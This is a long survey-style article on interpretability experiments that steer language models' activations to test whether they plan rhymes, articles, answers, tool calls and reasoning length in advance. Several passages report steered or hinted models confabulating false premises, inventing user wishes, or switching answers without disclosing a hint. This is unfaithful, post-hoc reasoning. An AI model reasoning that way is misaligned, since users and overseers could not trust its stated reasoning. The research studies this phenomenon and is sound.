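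*Attention heads* are the separate units within an attention layer that copy information between positions. Ma and Rui found that five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word, then patched the outputs of the top few together. Patching one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. When they patched only the part of each head's output that depended on the last word, the rate rose to 57%, about 90% of the rate from replacing the entire activation. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, but the result shows how the rhyme gets to the newline.

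Maar and colleagues also found two heads in Gemma2 9B that bring the rhyme into the second line by attending to both the last word of the first line and the newline. In four couplets, the researchers left the activations at the newline unsteered and replaced only the outputs of these two heads with their outputs under steering. At a point where the steered and unsteered lines diverge, this reproduced 59–93% of the shift in the model's preference between the two continuations. For example, it moved the model from "every trick" towards "sun and rain". The two heads have access to the rhyme throughout the second line, but they mostly influence word choice towards its end.

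The newline therefore holds a copy of the rhyme in these models, but the models still use the original. When Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to either the last word or the newline in Gemma3 27B, the model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme. It failed when they blocked both, and its wording favored the rhyme most when they blocked neither.

A feature in Gemma2 9B is consistent with this. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the newline after a first line that ends in such a word, but not to the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. If the feature merely reflected the sounds of recent words, it should respond at both newlines. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the newline, and Maar and colleagues could not steer that model at the newline.

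Gemma seems to store mostly a sound at the newline, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found features for a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models toward either "light" or "night", two words in the same rhyme family. Even the best settings shifted the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when steering between rhyme families. A sound leaves many endings open, so it gives a model less to prepare for than a particular word like "rabbit" does.

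### Why the studies disagree about backward planning

All of these experiments redirected the rhyme, but they differ in what they edited and in how, if at all, they evaluated the words leading up to it.

| Study | Edit | Position | Check on the earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Suppress or inject features for one word | Newline | Reading the resulting lines |
| Maar and colleagues | Add a vector for a rhyme family | Last word or newline | Does the wording alone bring back the rhyme? |
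| Hanna and Ameisen | Multiply features for a sound | End of the first line | Does the new wording make the new rhyme easier for a steered model? |
| Ma and Rui | Replace the whole activation | Last word or newline | None |

Ma and Rui's result concerns only where the model holds the rhyme. The prompts supply the first few words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", and Ma and Rui counted only the rhymes at the end. So Gemma-3-27B could pass their test without choosing earlier words that lead up to the rhyme.

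The other disagreement is harder to resolve, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and found signs of backward planning in them. Their test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steered wording raises the chance of an "-ight" word from 2% to 10% for a model that can't see the first line. Maar and colleagues would detect this, since 10% is well above chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, boosted rhyme features also push the model towards "-ight". If that push alone produces the rhyme about 40% of the time, a small effect from the wording could easily go unnoticed.

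The second comparison, without steering, has a similar problem. The original first line is still in the model's context and strongly favors a rhyme with it, which may outweigh wording that mildly favors another sound. The two sets of results are compatible if the coming rhyme only slightly influences Qwen's choice of words. Rhyme information that arrives only near the end of the line would produce this pattern.

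The editing methods also differ. An average over 85 lines captures whatever those lines share, including sounds that Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding features would miss. It may also capture things other than sound, such as the subjects common in lines ending in "-ight", and these could influence the wording of the second line without any planning.

Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B provide the strongest evidence from open models. Steering them at the newline redirected the rhyme and changed the words leading up to it, with scores close to those for steering at the last word. This rules out the objection that the edit only changed the cue. The effect was still smaller than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a single planned word seemed to decide how the whole line was built.

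### Articles, verbs and other small preparations

In ordinary prose, the choice of a word sometimes depends on the word that follows, as when a writer uses "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen built a test from 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" and then "accountant". The article comes only one word before its noun, but it has a single correct form, so nobody has to judge whether the context suits the planned word.

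At the final "is", they found features for the coming noun, such as one for "accountant". They set these features to zero in examples where the model chose the right article and multiplied them by 5 in examples where it chose the wrong one. Where "an" was correct, zeroing the features made it less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the model defaults to "a" without these features. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not improve performance.

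These edits take place where the model chooses the article, so "accountant" features might simply add to the score of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen ruled this out as the main explanation by freezing all other features at their normal values, so only the direct effect remained. Deleting the noun's features then did less harm, and boosting them made the correct article less likely as often as more likely. Most of the effect therefore passes through later features, including ones that promote "an". When they boosted the noun's features in unrelated stories, the noun often appeared, but rarely with "a" or "an" before it, so the features evidently don't promote an article wherever they are active.

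The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that writing "an" is just the start of writing that word. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" before "1". "Is 1" is much less plausibly a single word, yet editing the features for "1" changed the verb in much the same way.

The pattern extended to Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English puts "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Using ten sentences that call for different measure words, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planned noun's features with those of another noun. The measure word changed to match in up to 52% of cases, and in about half as many when they blocked indirect effects. In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, their edits had little effect, and the models had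 few features for the upcoming noun that could be edited.

Maar and colleagues also studied the choice of article, but steered with a vector instead of features. They wrote questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale", and added the difference in mean activations between the two sets of questions at a token near the end of a question. In all 23 models, this shifted the choice between "a" and "an" toward the one that fits the new answer. Steering changed the answer itself less reliably. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun far less often than questions written for that noun did. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

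This is weaker evidence of backward planning than the feature edits are. Every question about an elephant also calls for "an", so the vector may represent the article as well as the animal. Steering could then change the article directly, and the article could help change the noun, whereas in a plan the noun determines the article.

A small follow-up with Gemma3 27B partly deals with this problem. Maar and colleagues asked questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began the answer with "Now there", which the model would normally continue with "are 3". For this prompt, steering at the question mark towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So in this case the vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb.

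The results are weaker across the full set of questions. Steering from 3 towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. Steering from 1 towards 3 produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never "3". An edit to a planned number should change both the verb and the number, so in most of these cases the vector probably changed the verb through some mechanism other than a planned number.

The control with "is" was necessary because in some models the verb changes the number. When Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the wrong verb, the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters often adjusted the number to agree with it. Smaller versions kept the correct number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could compute the answer but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

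### The effect of model size

On the article task, Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always used "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes used "an" correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter model used it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. When the mid-sized models failed, they had far fewer active features for the planned noun than when they succeeded. Boosting the features that were active often corrected the article, so these models already had the link from noun to article but represented the noun too weakly.

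Even the 14-billion-parameter model was unreliable at preparing for a planned word with a longer phrase. Hanna and Ameisen found a few couplets in which a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". They boosted such features while the model continued children's stories. In one continuation, a girl who "saw a cat and started to follow it" instead "saw a cat in the night". The larger models often wrote the boosted word, but only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained it, stayed coherent up to that point and prepared for it with a suitable phrase. According to Hanna and Ameisen, forward planning improves with model size sooner than backward planning does.

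Maar and colleagues find that planning begins at a much smaller model size, 1 billion parameters, largely because their test is more lenient. It requires only that the wording favor the rhyme more than chance would. They agree that the effects grow with model size, and also find them stronger in instruction-tuned models than in the base versions.

Model size does not explain why some models use the newline. Ma and Rui found no effect there in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they tested, while Maar and colleagues found a clear one in Gemma2 9B, which has about an eighth as many parameters. Within the Gemma-3 family, the effect is absent at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion. Yet in all three families Ma and Rui studied, the advantage of probes at the newline over probes at later tokens grows with model size, even in models that do not use the newline. Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3 27B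 come from the same developer, so something in their architecture or training may matter, but none of the experiments isolates it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage a model to prepare for later words. During training, the model predicts each token of a human-written text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalized slightly for that token, but it then receives the correct "an" and can predict the noun without difficulty. When a model generates its own text, it has to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect stronger pressure to plan in models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, but their experiments with Qwen-3 did not test this.

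## Can the answer be changed before the reasoning is written?

A rhyme comes only a few words after the point where an edit can change it. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering a question, a hundred tokens or more may separate the prompt from the answer, and that text is supposed to determine the answer. If the answer is already fixed by the end of the prompt, the chain of thought is *post-hoc reasoning*, which justifies a conclusion instead of producing it. Editing the early representation of the answer should then change the conclusion, and the reasoning should either change to match the new conclusion or fail to support it.

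*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026) is the revised version of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. In it, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso looked for such early answers in two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model four tasks of yes-or-no questions. For each task, they used 500 questions to compute a difference-in-means vector at the last token before the reasoning, and another 500 to test it. The same vector serves as the probe, which scores an activation by how closely its direction matches the vector's.

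The AUC (area under the curve) in the table is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to a random one it will answer "no". Chance is 0.5 and a perfect AUC is 1. The last column shows how much written reasoning improves accuracy, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Example | Probe AUC | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Does a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point |
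| Social Chemistry | Is "telling on people" appropriate? | 0.99–1.00 | None |
| Sports Understanding | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points |
| Logical Deduction | Given the order of three books, is the black one leftmost? | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points |

Cox and colleagues attribute the weak probe scores on Logical Deduction to the usefulness of reasoning on that task. If the model works out the answer while it writes, the end of the prompt can't contain it yet. This explanation fits the differences between tasks, but not those between models on the same task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on Logical Deduction, from 65% to 90% accuracy, but has the best probe score, 0.88. Gemma 2 2B has the worst, 0.69, and was right only 62% of the time with or without reasoning. Many of its answers may have been close to guesses, which no probe could predict.

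Another of their experiments also complicates the explanation. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. On Logical Deduction, the models changed their answer in at most 20% of cases. Qwen 2.5 3B never changed its answer, although its probe score on this task is only 0.69. It could evidently reach the same answers without writing any reasoning, even though the probe could barely detect them at the end of the prompt. The model may compute the answer from the question only when it has to give it, or it may represent the answer early in a form that a difference in means misses.

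The researchers also had GPT-5 make small changes to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On Anachronisms, the models switched answers in 52–78% of cases, more than on any other task, even though the probe predicts answers on that task almost perfectly. So a model can abandon an answer that a probe predicted in advance if the reasoning implies a different one. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed before the reasoning but "held defeasibly".

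### How often steering flips the answer

In the steering experiment, Cox and colleagues used only questions the model had answered correctly, so every flip turned a right answer into a wrong one. They added the vector at every token after the prompt and raised the strength in steps of 2 until the models stopped giving usable answers, which usually happened before the maximum of 20. In their earlier version of the experiment, on Gemma 2 9B alone, flips became more common up to a strength of 8. Beyond that, too many responses were too incoherent to grade.

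Across the five models, steering flipped answers in over 50% of cases. The answer vector flipped more answers than the orthogonal vectors in every combination of model and task, but because the orthogonal vectors' flip rate levels off near 50%, the gap between the two matters more than the answer vector's flip rate. The gap was widest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B because orthogonal vectors flipped fewer answers there, not because the answer vector worked unusually well. A flip rate that might only reflect disruption in a small model is therefore good evidence of a specific effect in a larger one.

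The control questions also included some that the model had originally answered wrongly. Those answers were presumably easier to change, which would make the control vectors look more effective than they are. The comparison therefore probably understates how much the direction matters.

### False premises and unsupported answers

The reasoning a steered model writes gives some indication of how its answer flips. Cox and colleagues use the example "Lionel Messi shot a free throw", which is implausible because Messi plays soccer and free throws belong to basketball. A model steered towards "plausible" can make up a premise that supports that answer, such as that Messi is a basketball player (*confabulation*). Or it can state both facts correctly and still call the sentence plausible (*non-entailment*). If a premise is false and the answer still doesn't follow, Cox and colleagues call it *hallucination*.

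Gemma 2 9B produced clear cases of both confabulation and non-entailment in the earlier experiment. It confabulated when asked about a basketball player who "scored a bicycle kick", writing that bicycle kicks are common in basketball and concluding that the sentence was plausible. The non-entailment case came when it was asked whether Wayne Rooney threw a touchdown in the Super Bowl. It correctly described Rooney as a soccer player and touchdowns as part of American football, but still concluded that the sentence was plausible. GPT-4 classified 69 steered responses about sports, 34 as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation.

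The larger study is less clear-cut. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each steered response contained a false premise and whether its answer followed from its written reasoning. They then had it judge a random sample of 200 of these responses again.

| Label | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entailment | 40 | 35 |
| Confabulation | 47 | 41 |
| Hallucination | 108 | 122 |
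| Sound reasoning | 5 | 2 |

The label stayed the same in 81.5% of cases, and nearly all changes were between hallucination and one of the other two errors. The few "sound" labels are mistakes by the judge, because all of these answers were wrong. Hallucination became more common as steering grew stronger and was consistently more common on Logical Deduction than on the other tasks. In one such response, Gemma 2 2B misdescribed the information it had about the order of three birds and then wrote that it was "implausible to assume the statement is plausible".

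### Does the edit change a stored answer?

One objection is that steering only breaks the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues reply that orthogonal vectors of the same length should then flip as many answers, and that a broken model would not produce false premises that fit its conclusion. These replies make breakdown alone an unlikely explanation. But the second applies only to the confabulations, which are less than a quarter of the 200 sampled flips, while more than half are hallucinations. A vector can both damage the reasoning and push the answer in a particular direction, and this seems to have happened in many of the flips.

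In the earlier work, Cox and colleagues discussed another explanation for the confabulations. Steering might change what the model represents as true about athletes and sports, and the written reasoning would then faithfully report those altered facts. They found this unconvincing for flips towards "plausible". General skepticism could lead the model to call a sentence implausible, since any false premise is enough, but calling it plausible requires the athlete and the action to match. The model matched them across many sports, which Cox and colleagues took as a sign that it plans its reasoning to support a predetermined conclusion.

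The examples can be explained without such a plan. In all three printed confabulations, the model names the athlete's sport correctly and then assigns the action to that sport, as in "Getting on base is a common action in football". The vector acts on every generated token, including when the model chooses the word "football". A bias towards saying that things belong together would be enough to produce this sentence, even if the model had no representation of its final answer.

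Cox and colleagues argue that steering does not change the answer solely through the written reasoning. They cite cases of non-entailment, where the reasoning stays correct but the answer changes anyway. In one, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest". The written reasoning can't explain that answer. However, they acknowledge that an edit acting directly on the answer token would also produce this pattern.

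The models answer with "(A)" or "(B)", and the researchers shuffled which letter meant "yes", so a vector that favored one letter could not flip answers consistently. But later layers could still convert a push towards "yes" into the matching letter when the model answers. The edit would then work even if the model had stored no answer at the end of the prompt.

Cox and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is about where the edit acts and doesn't affect what the vector means. They computed the vector only from activations before the reasoning, and it changes the content of the reasoning as well as the answer. They also used the *logit lens*, which treats the vector as a final activation and lists the tokens it would make most likely. For Anachronisms, the lists for most models include "impossible", and for Social Chemistry they include words like "inappropriate" and "unacceptable", among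 many unrelated fragments.

From this they infer that the vector represents a general concept, such as impossibility, which settles the answer once it is combined with the question. That is a narrower claim than the term "pre-committed answer" suggests. A model may represent something about the question, such as the impossibility of an iPhone at Iwo Jima, without having fixed its answer. This would explain why altered reasoning so often overturned the answers on Anachronisms. Cox and colleagues leave open whether steering edits a commitment.

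When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, their method hardly worked. The probe scored above 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly more answers than orthogonal vectors did. They suspect that reasoning models compute their answers mostly during the reasoning, because reinforcement learning has trained them to make the reasoning useful.

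The architecture may also be responsible. GPT-OSS is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because they thought this architecture needed a different technique.

### Decisions to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied a model's decision to call a *tool*, an external function such as a weather service, or reply in text. One benchmark, When2Call, includes requests that a tool can handle and others where the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. They made a second test from BFCL, another collection of tool-use tasks, by combining requests that fit an available tool with requests that don't.

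A linear probe at the last position before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC dropped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

Some of this success may come from the wording of the requests, since the two kinds of BFCL examples come from different parts of the collection and a probe could learn to tell their wording apart. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene, and compares probes with a baseline that uses only the text. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe predicted its decision beforehand with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the baseline. When the model was about to reason, a probe at the same position did little better than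 the baseline. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976. A reasoning model may therefore have no early decision to edit, even when the same prompt produces one in a model that answers immediately.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* also failed to find an early answer in a reasoning model, this time on multiple-choice questions. Just before the model mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe identified that option in 79% of cases and the final answer in only 30%. The difference may be somewhat inflated because models tend to discuss options in order. With shuffled labels, the probe still picked the next option 43% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

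To steer tool calls, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the difference in means between "tool" and "no tool" decisions at the same position. They applied it to both the prompt and the generated tokens, adding it to make calls more likely or subtracting it to make them less likely. Each rate below comes from 100 examples on which the unsteered model had made the opposite decision to the one being steered toward.

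| Model and benchmark | Strengths | Calls removed | Calls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the detailed results include a rate below 7%. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues used a vector from an unrelated task, separating true statements from false ones. This vector comes from activations of similar size, and it flipped no decisions. It is a stricter control than a random vector, and the result suggests that the tool-call vector carries information specific to this decision.

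Steering failed most clearly on GLM-Z1-9B with When2Call, where tripling the strength did not remove more tool calls. Judges saw no meaningful difference between most of the steered and unsteered responses there. The same model was the easiest to steer on BFCL, so the failure does not apply to the model in general. The researchers used larger strengths on BFCL because GLM's activation vectors are much longer there, so the strengths are not comparable between the two benchmarks.

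For each model, benchmark and direction, the unsteered responses were longer on average where steering flipped the decision than where it didn't. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 420 tokens of reasoning before the When2Call decisions that steering changed to tool calls, and 158 before those it didn't change. Longer reasoning probably indicates a harder decision, so steering may work mainly where the model was already close to choosing the other option.

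There are exceptions. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe predicted a tool call with more than 99.9% probability, and the unsteered model made the call after a few sentences. Under steering, Qwen3-4B treated the missing state name as a problem, wrote nearly three times as much and then requested more details.

Steering generally made the reasoning longer, but longer reasoning did not always lead to a different answer. When Qwen3-4B still made its When2Call tool calls after being steered against them, its reasoning grew from 208 to 477 tokens on average. In one case, the reasoning went back and forth on whether a weather function could accept a Mexican state instead of a city, and the model then made the same call as before. When steering towards a tool call failed, the length barely changed.

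How the model justified a flip depended on the direction. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available function set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same limitation in its reasoning but then decided that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared responses in which steering had changed the decision with the unsteered ones. Where steering added a tool call on When2Call, the two judges gave the same label to 58 of Qwen3-4B's responses. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, parameter values or user wishes to support the call. Where steering removed a call, the judges agreed on the label for 27 responses and found no such inventions. Most of these responses showed repeated hesitation.

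This difference may arise because a model that calls a tool without the necessary information has to supply that information itself, whereas it needs only a doubt to justify not calling the tool. The judges also knew which response was steered and in what direction, and this may have made them more inclined to see rationalization.

### Does the steered reasoning explain the answer?

Qwen3-4B was harder to steer when it answered without written reasoning. On When2Call, at the highest strength, steering added tool calls in 29% of cases without reasoning and 62% with it. If the model had fully made its decision before the reasoning, skipping the reasoning should have made little difference. The larger effect with reasoning suggests that steering works partly through what the model writes, although reasoning also gives the researchers more tokens to edit. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade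 and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reasoning can make models more susceptible to steering with emotion vectors.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) separates the effect of steering from that of the reasoning text more directly, using reasoning models that decide whether to decline a request. The same kind of steering changed the outcome in 39% of cases when the original reasoning stayed in place, 70% when the model gave no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. Keeping the original reasoning therefore weakens the steering, and most of the effect depends on the model being able to rewrite it. But 39% is still a substantial share, and the wording of the reasoning can't explain those changes because it stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show whether the new reasoning would be enough on its own if the steering stopped before the answer.

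An edit made only to activations in the prompt could not act directly on the answer token. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* identifies a promising place for such an edit. In three model families, activations at the end of each answer option, and at the delimiter after it, contain a direction that represents whether the model treats that option as correct. Steering along this direction made the models confabulate reasoning for the chosen option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on step-by-step mathematics, where a model is more likely to need the intermediate results.

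Models also rationalize without any edit to their activations. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model that often reasons soundly but then gives an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning, much like non-entailment under steering. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied a pattern closer to confabulation. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that an expert favored option A, and looked for cases where the model switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint. A probe applied before the reasoning predicted these switches about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of the reasoning.

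The hinted option was easy to decode at the start of the reasoning, close to undetectable in the middle and easy to decode again near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin interpret this as the model returning to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint stays in the prompt, so the model could look it up again when it produces its answer, as Qwen-3 does with rhymes.

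## Can the length of a response be set from inside the model?

Unlike a rhyme or a yes-or-no answer, length is a quantity, so an edit can make a response slightly shorter, much too short or exactly as long as the user wanted. In a reasoning model, the written reasoning and the final answer have separate lengths, and an edit may affect only one of them. If the prompt states a limit, such as three sentences, researchers can also measure how often the response keeps to it.

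Much of the work concerns reasoning length, because reasoning models often *overthink*. They keep checking the answer to an easy question long after they have found it, and every extra token takes time and computing power.

### A direction that separates hard from easy questions

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, steered five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, and the fifth is QwQ-32B. They first fitted a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the token that opens the reasoning. On mathematics problems, the predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the true number.

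They built their steering vector from problem difficulty, however, rather than from these lengths. The MATH dataset sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. They computed four difference-in-means vectors at the same token position, one from level 1 to each higher level.

The four vectors point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of around 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. Subtracting the same average to compute each vector makes them somewhat alike, but the similarity would be only about 0.5 if the averages were otherwise unrelated. The vectors differ mainly in size, which grows with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the number of extra reasoning tokens the models write at each level. Sheng and colleagues infer that a model sets its reasoning length in advance through the size of a single vector in this direction.

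A direction that represents difficulty would show the same pattern, since harder problems take more reasoning. Comparing problems of equal difficulty that lead to long and short reasoning could separate length from difficulty, but the researchers built these vectors only from differences between difficulty levels. They also fed the vectors into their length probe and got mostly positive predictions. This adds little evidence, because the result is essentially the probe's average prediction for hard problems minus its average for easy ones, which should be positive for any probe that works.

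### The effect on tokens and accuracy

To steer, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors and added the result at every layer and every token position, with strengths from −0.2 to 0.2. These values look small, but the edits accumulate from layer to layer.

On mathematics problems, negative strengths shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, while positive strengths lengthened it. The final answer stayed about the same length, so the vector does not make the model write less of everything.

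The table shows results for four of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Each cell gives the average number of reasoning tokens, followed by accuracy.

| Model | −0.2 | −0.1 | No steering | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (6%) | 5,251 (22%) | 6,998 (34%) | 7,876 (40%) | 8,380 (40%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15%) | 3,910 (23%) | 6,366 (51%) | 5,927 (52%) | 5,137 (50%) |
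| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17%) | 1,613 (19%) | 5,881 (56%) | 6,810 (60%) | 7,274 (54%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48%) | 7,368 (59%) | 8,088 (61%) | 8,763 (60%) | 9,863 (56%) |

Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so a model that scores 6% must often be failing to give a valid answer. The strongest negative settings therefore impair the model's answers as well as shortening its reasoning. QwQ-32B is much more robust. At a setting of −0.1, it wrote 9% fewer tokens and lost about one point of accuracy.

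The 14-billion-parameter model is an exception to the claim that positive steering lengthens reasoning. Its reasoning on GPQA became shorter with both positive and negative steering, and the same happened when it wrote code. If the vector simply set the planned length, adding more of it should not have shortened the reasoning.

Moderate steering toward longer reasoning raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Stronger steering brought no further improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. The largest single gain was 5.8 points on AIME 2024. Each model attempted that competition's 30 problems eight times, so the gain amounts to 14 more correct attempts out of 240. Sheng and colleagues tried several steering strengths, and choosing the best one by its accuracy on the test problems would produce small gains even if steering had no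 effect.

Shortening a model's reasoning reduces accuracy more when the question needs more reasoning. On general-knowledge questions and the easiest MATH problems, steering could shorten the reasoning considerably without reducing accuracy. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained to imitate R1, lost almost 8 points of accuracy on a broader set of MATH problems when steering shortened its reasoning by just 12%. This model was also far more sensitive to steering than the Qwen models, and its experiments used steering strengths one-tenth as large.

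In one case, the smallest model's accuracy on a code-execution test rose from 9% to 26% when steering cut its reasoning from 4,682 to 1,972 tokens. Sheng and colleagues found that this model tends to lose track of its instructions in very long responses, and that some responses hit the token limit before they are complete.

### How an edit can end the reasoning early

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it produces a special *end-of-thinking token*. If the model has a 2% chance of producing this token at each paragraph break, it will write 50 paragraphs on average. Adding 0.7 to the token's score roughly doubles its odds, which raises the chance to about 4% and cuts the average to 25 paragraphs. The length changes even though the model never stored a number of paragraphs.

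Steering could shorten or lengthen the reasoning by changing the score of the end-of-thinking token, because Sheng and colleagues edit every position, including those where the model could end its reasoning. They found that negative steering raises this score and positive steering lowers it. Steering affected this token much more than it affected randomly chosen tokens or the token that ends the whole response. This would also explain why the final answer, which ends with a different token, keeps its length.

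The researchers argue that the change in the token's score results from planning rather than causing it. One of their reasons is that steering also changes the scores of words typical of long reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Hmm". But the reported changes for "Wait" are smaller than one ten-millionth, far too small to affect the text. Only "Alright" changed noticeably, by −0.2 at the strongest negative setting.

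Their other reason comes from an experiment in which they left the activations unchanged and multiplied the score of the end-of-thinking token. Doubling the score cut the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but its final answer grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and its accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. In the other four models, doubling the score changed the reasoning length by less than 4%. When the score was multiplied by 0.8, all five models got almost no answers right, and most of them reasoned for more than 10,000 tokens.

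However, multiplying a token's score is a poor substitute for steering because the effect depends on the score's sign. Doubling a score of 5 makes the token more likely, while doubling a score of −5 makes it less likely. A closer test would add to the token's score the same amount that steering adds. Researchers could also steer the activations while holding the token's score at its normal value. If the reasoning still became shorter, steering would also have to work through something other than that score.

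One printed example suggests that the vector switches the model to a terser way of solving problems, partly because it involves less checking. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B computed 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on to −100, it found the answer, −50, by pairing the numbers, then confirmed it by other methods, using 2,253 tokens in total. The steered model paired the numbers once and stopped. The normal reasoning also opens with "Okay, so I have this problem", while the steered version opens with "First, I observe", a difference that a higher chance of stopping cannot explain.

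Sheng and colleagues do not report steering with a random vector of the same size, or an edit restricted to the token that opens the reasoning, where they found their steering vector. If the model reads its planned length from that token, an edit there alone should change how long the model reasons.

### Other ways to shorten reasoning

Several methods derive a steering vector from reasoning that a model has already written. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a single pair of examples, one with long reasoning and one with short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding the vector lengthened or shortened the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, depending on the vector's sign, and they report that accuracy was maintained. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method by Lin and colleagues, Controlling Thinking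 Speed, which applies principal component analysis to the differences between activations in fast and slow reasoning. These vectors capture what brief reasoning looks like once it is under way, so even a strong effect would not show that the model had set a length beforehand.

*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reads length information from the activations but does not edit them. At each paragraph break, a linear regression fitted on 600 mathematics problems estimates how much reasoning remains. DyCon treats the remaining length as a measure of difficulty, scaled from 0 to 1. It then lowers the scores of words that introduce further reflection, and lowers them more when the difficulty is low.

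The reduction also depends on m, the amount by which a word's score exceeds the average score of all tokens. The reduction is (1 − d)m when d is below a threshold and (1 − d)√m when it is above. For a reflection word with m = 9, DyCon lowers the score by 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 if d is 0.2 and below the threshold, but by only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 if d is 0.8 and above it. The smaller reduction lets the model keep reflecting on a hard step.

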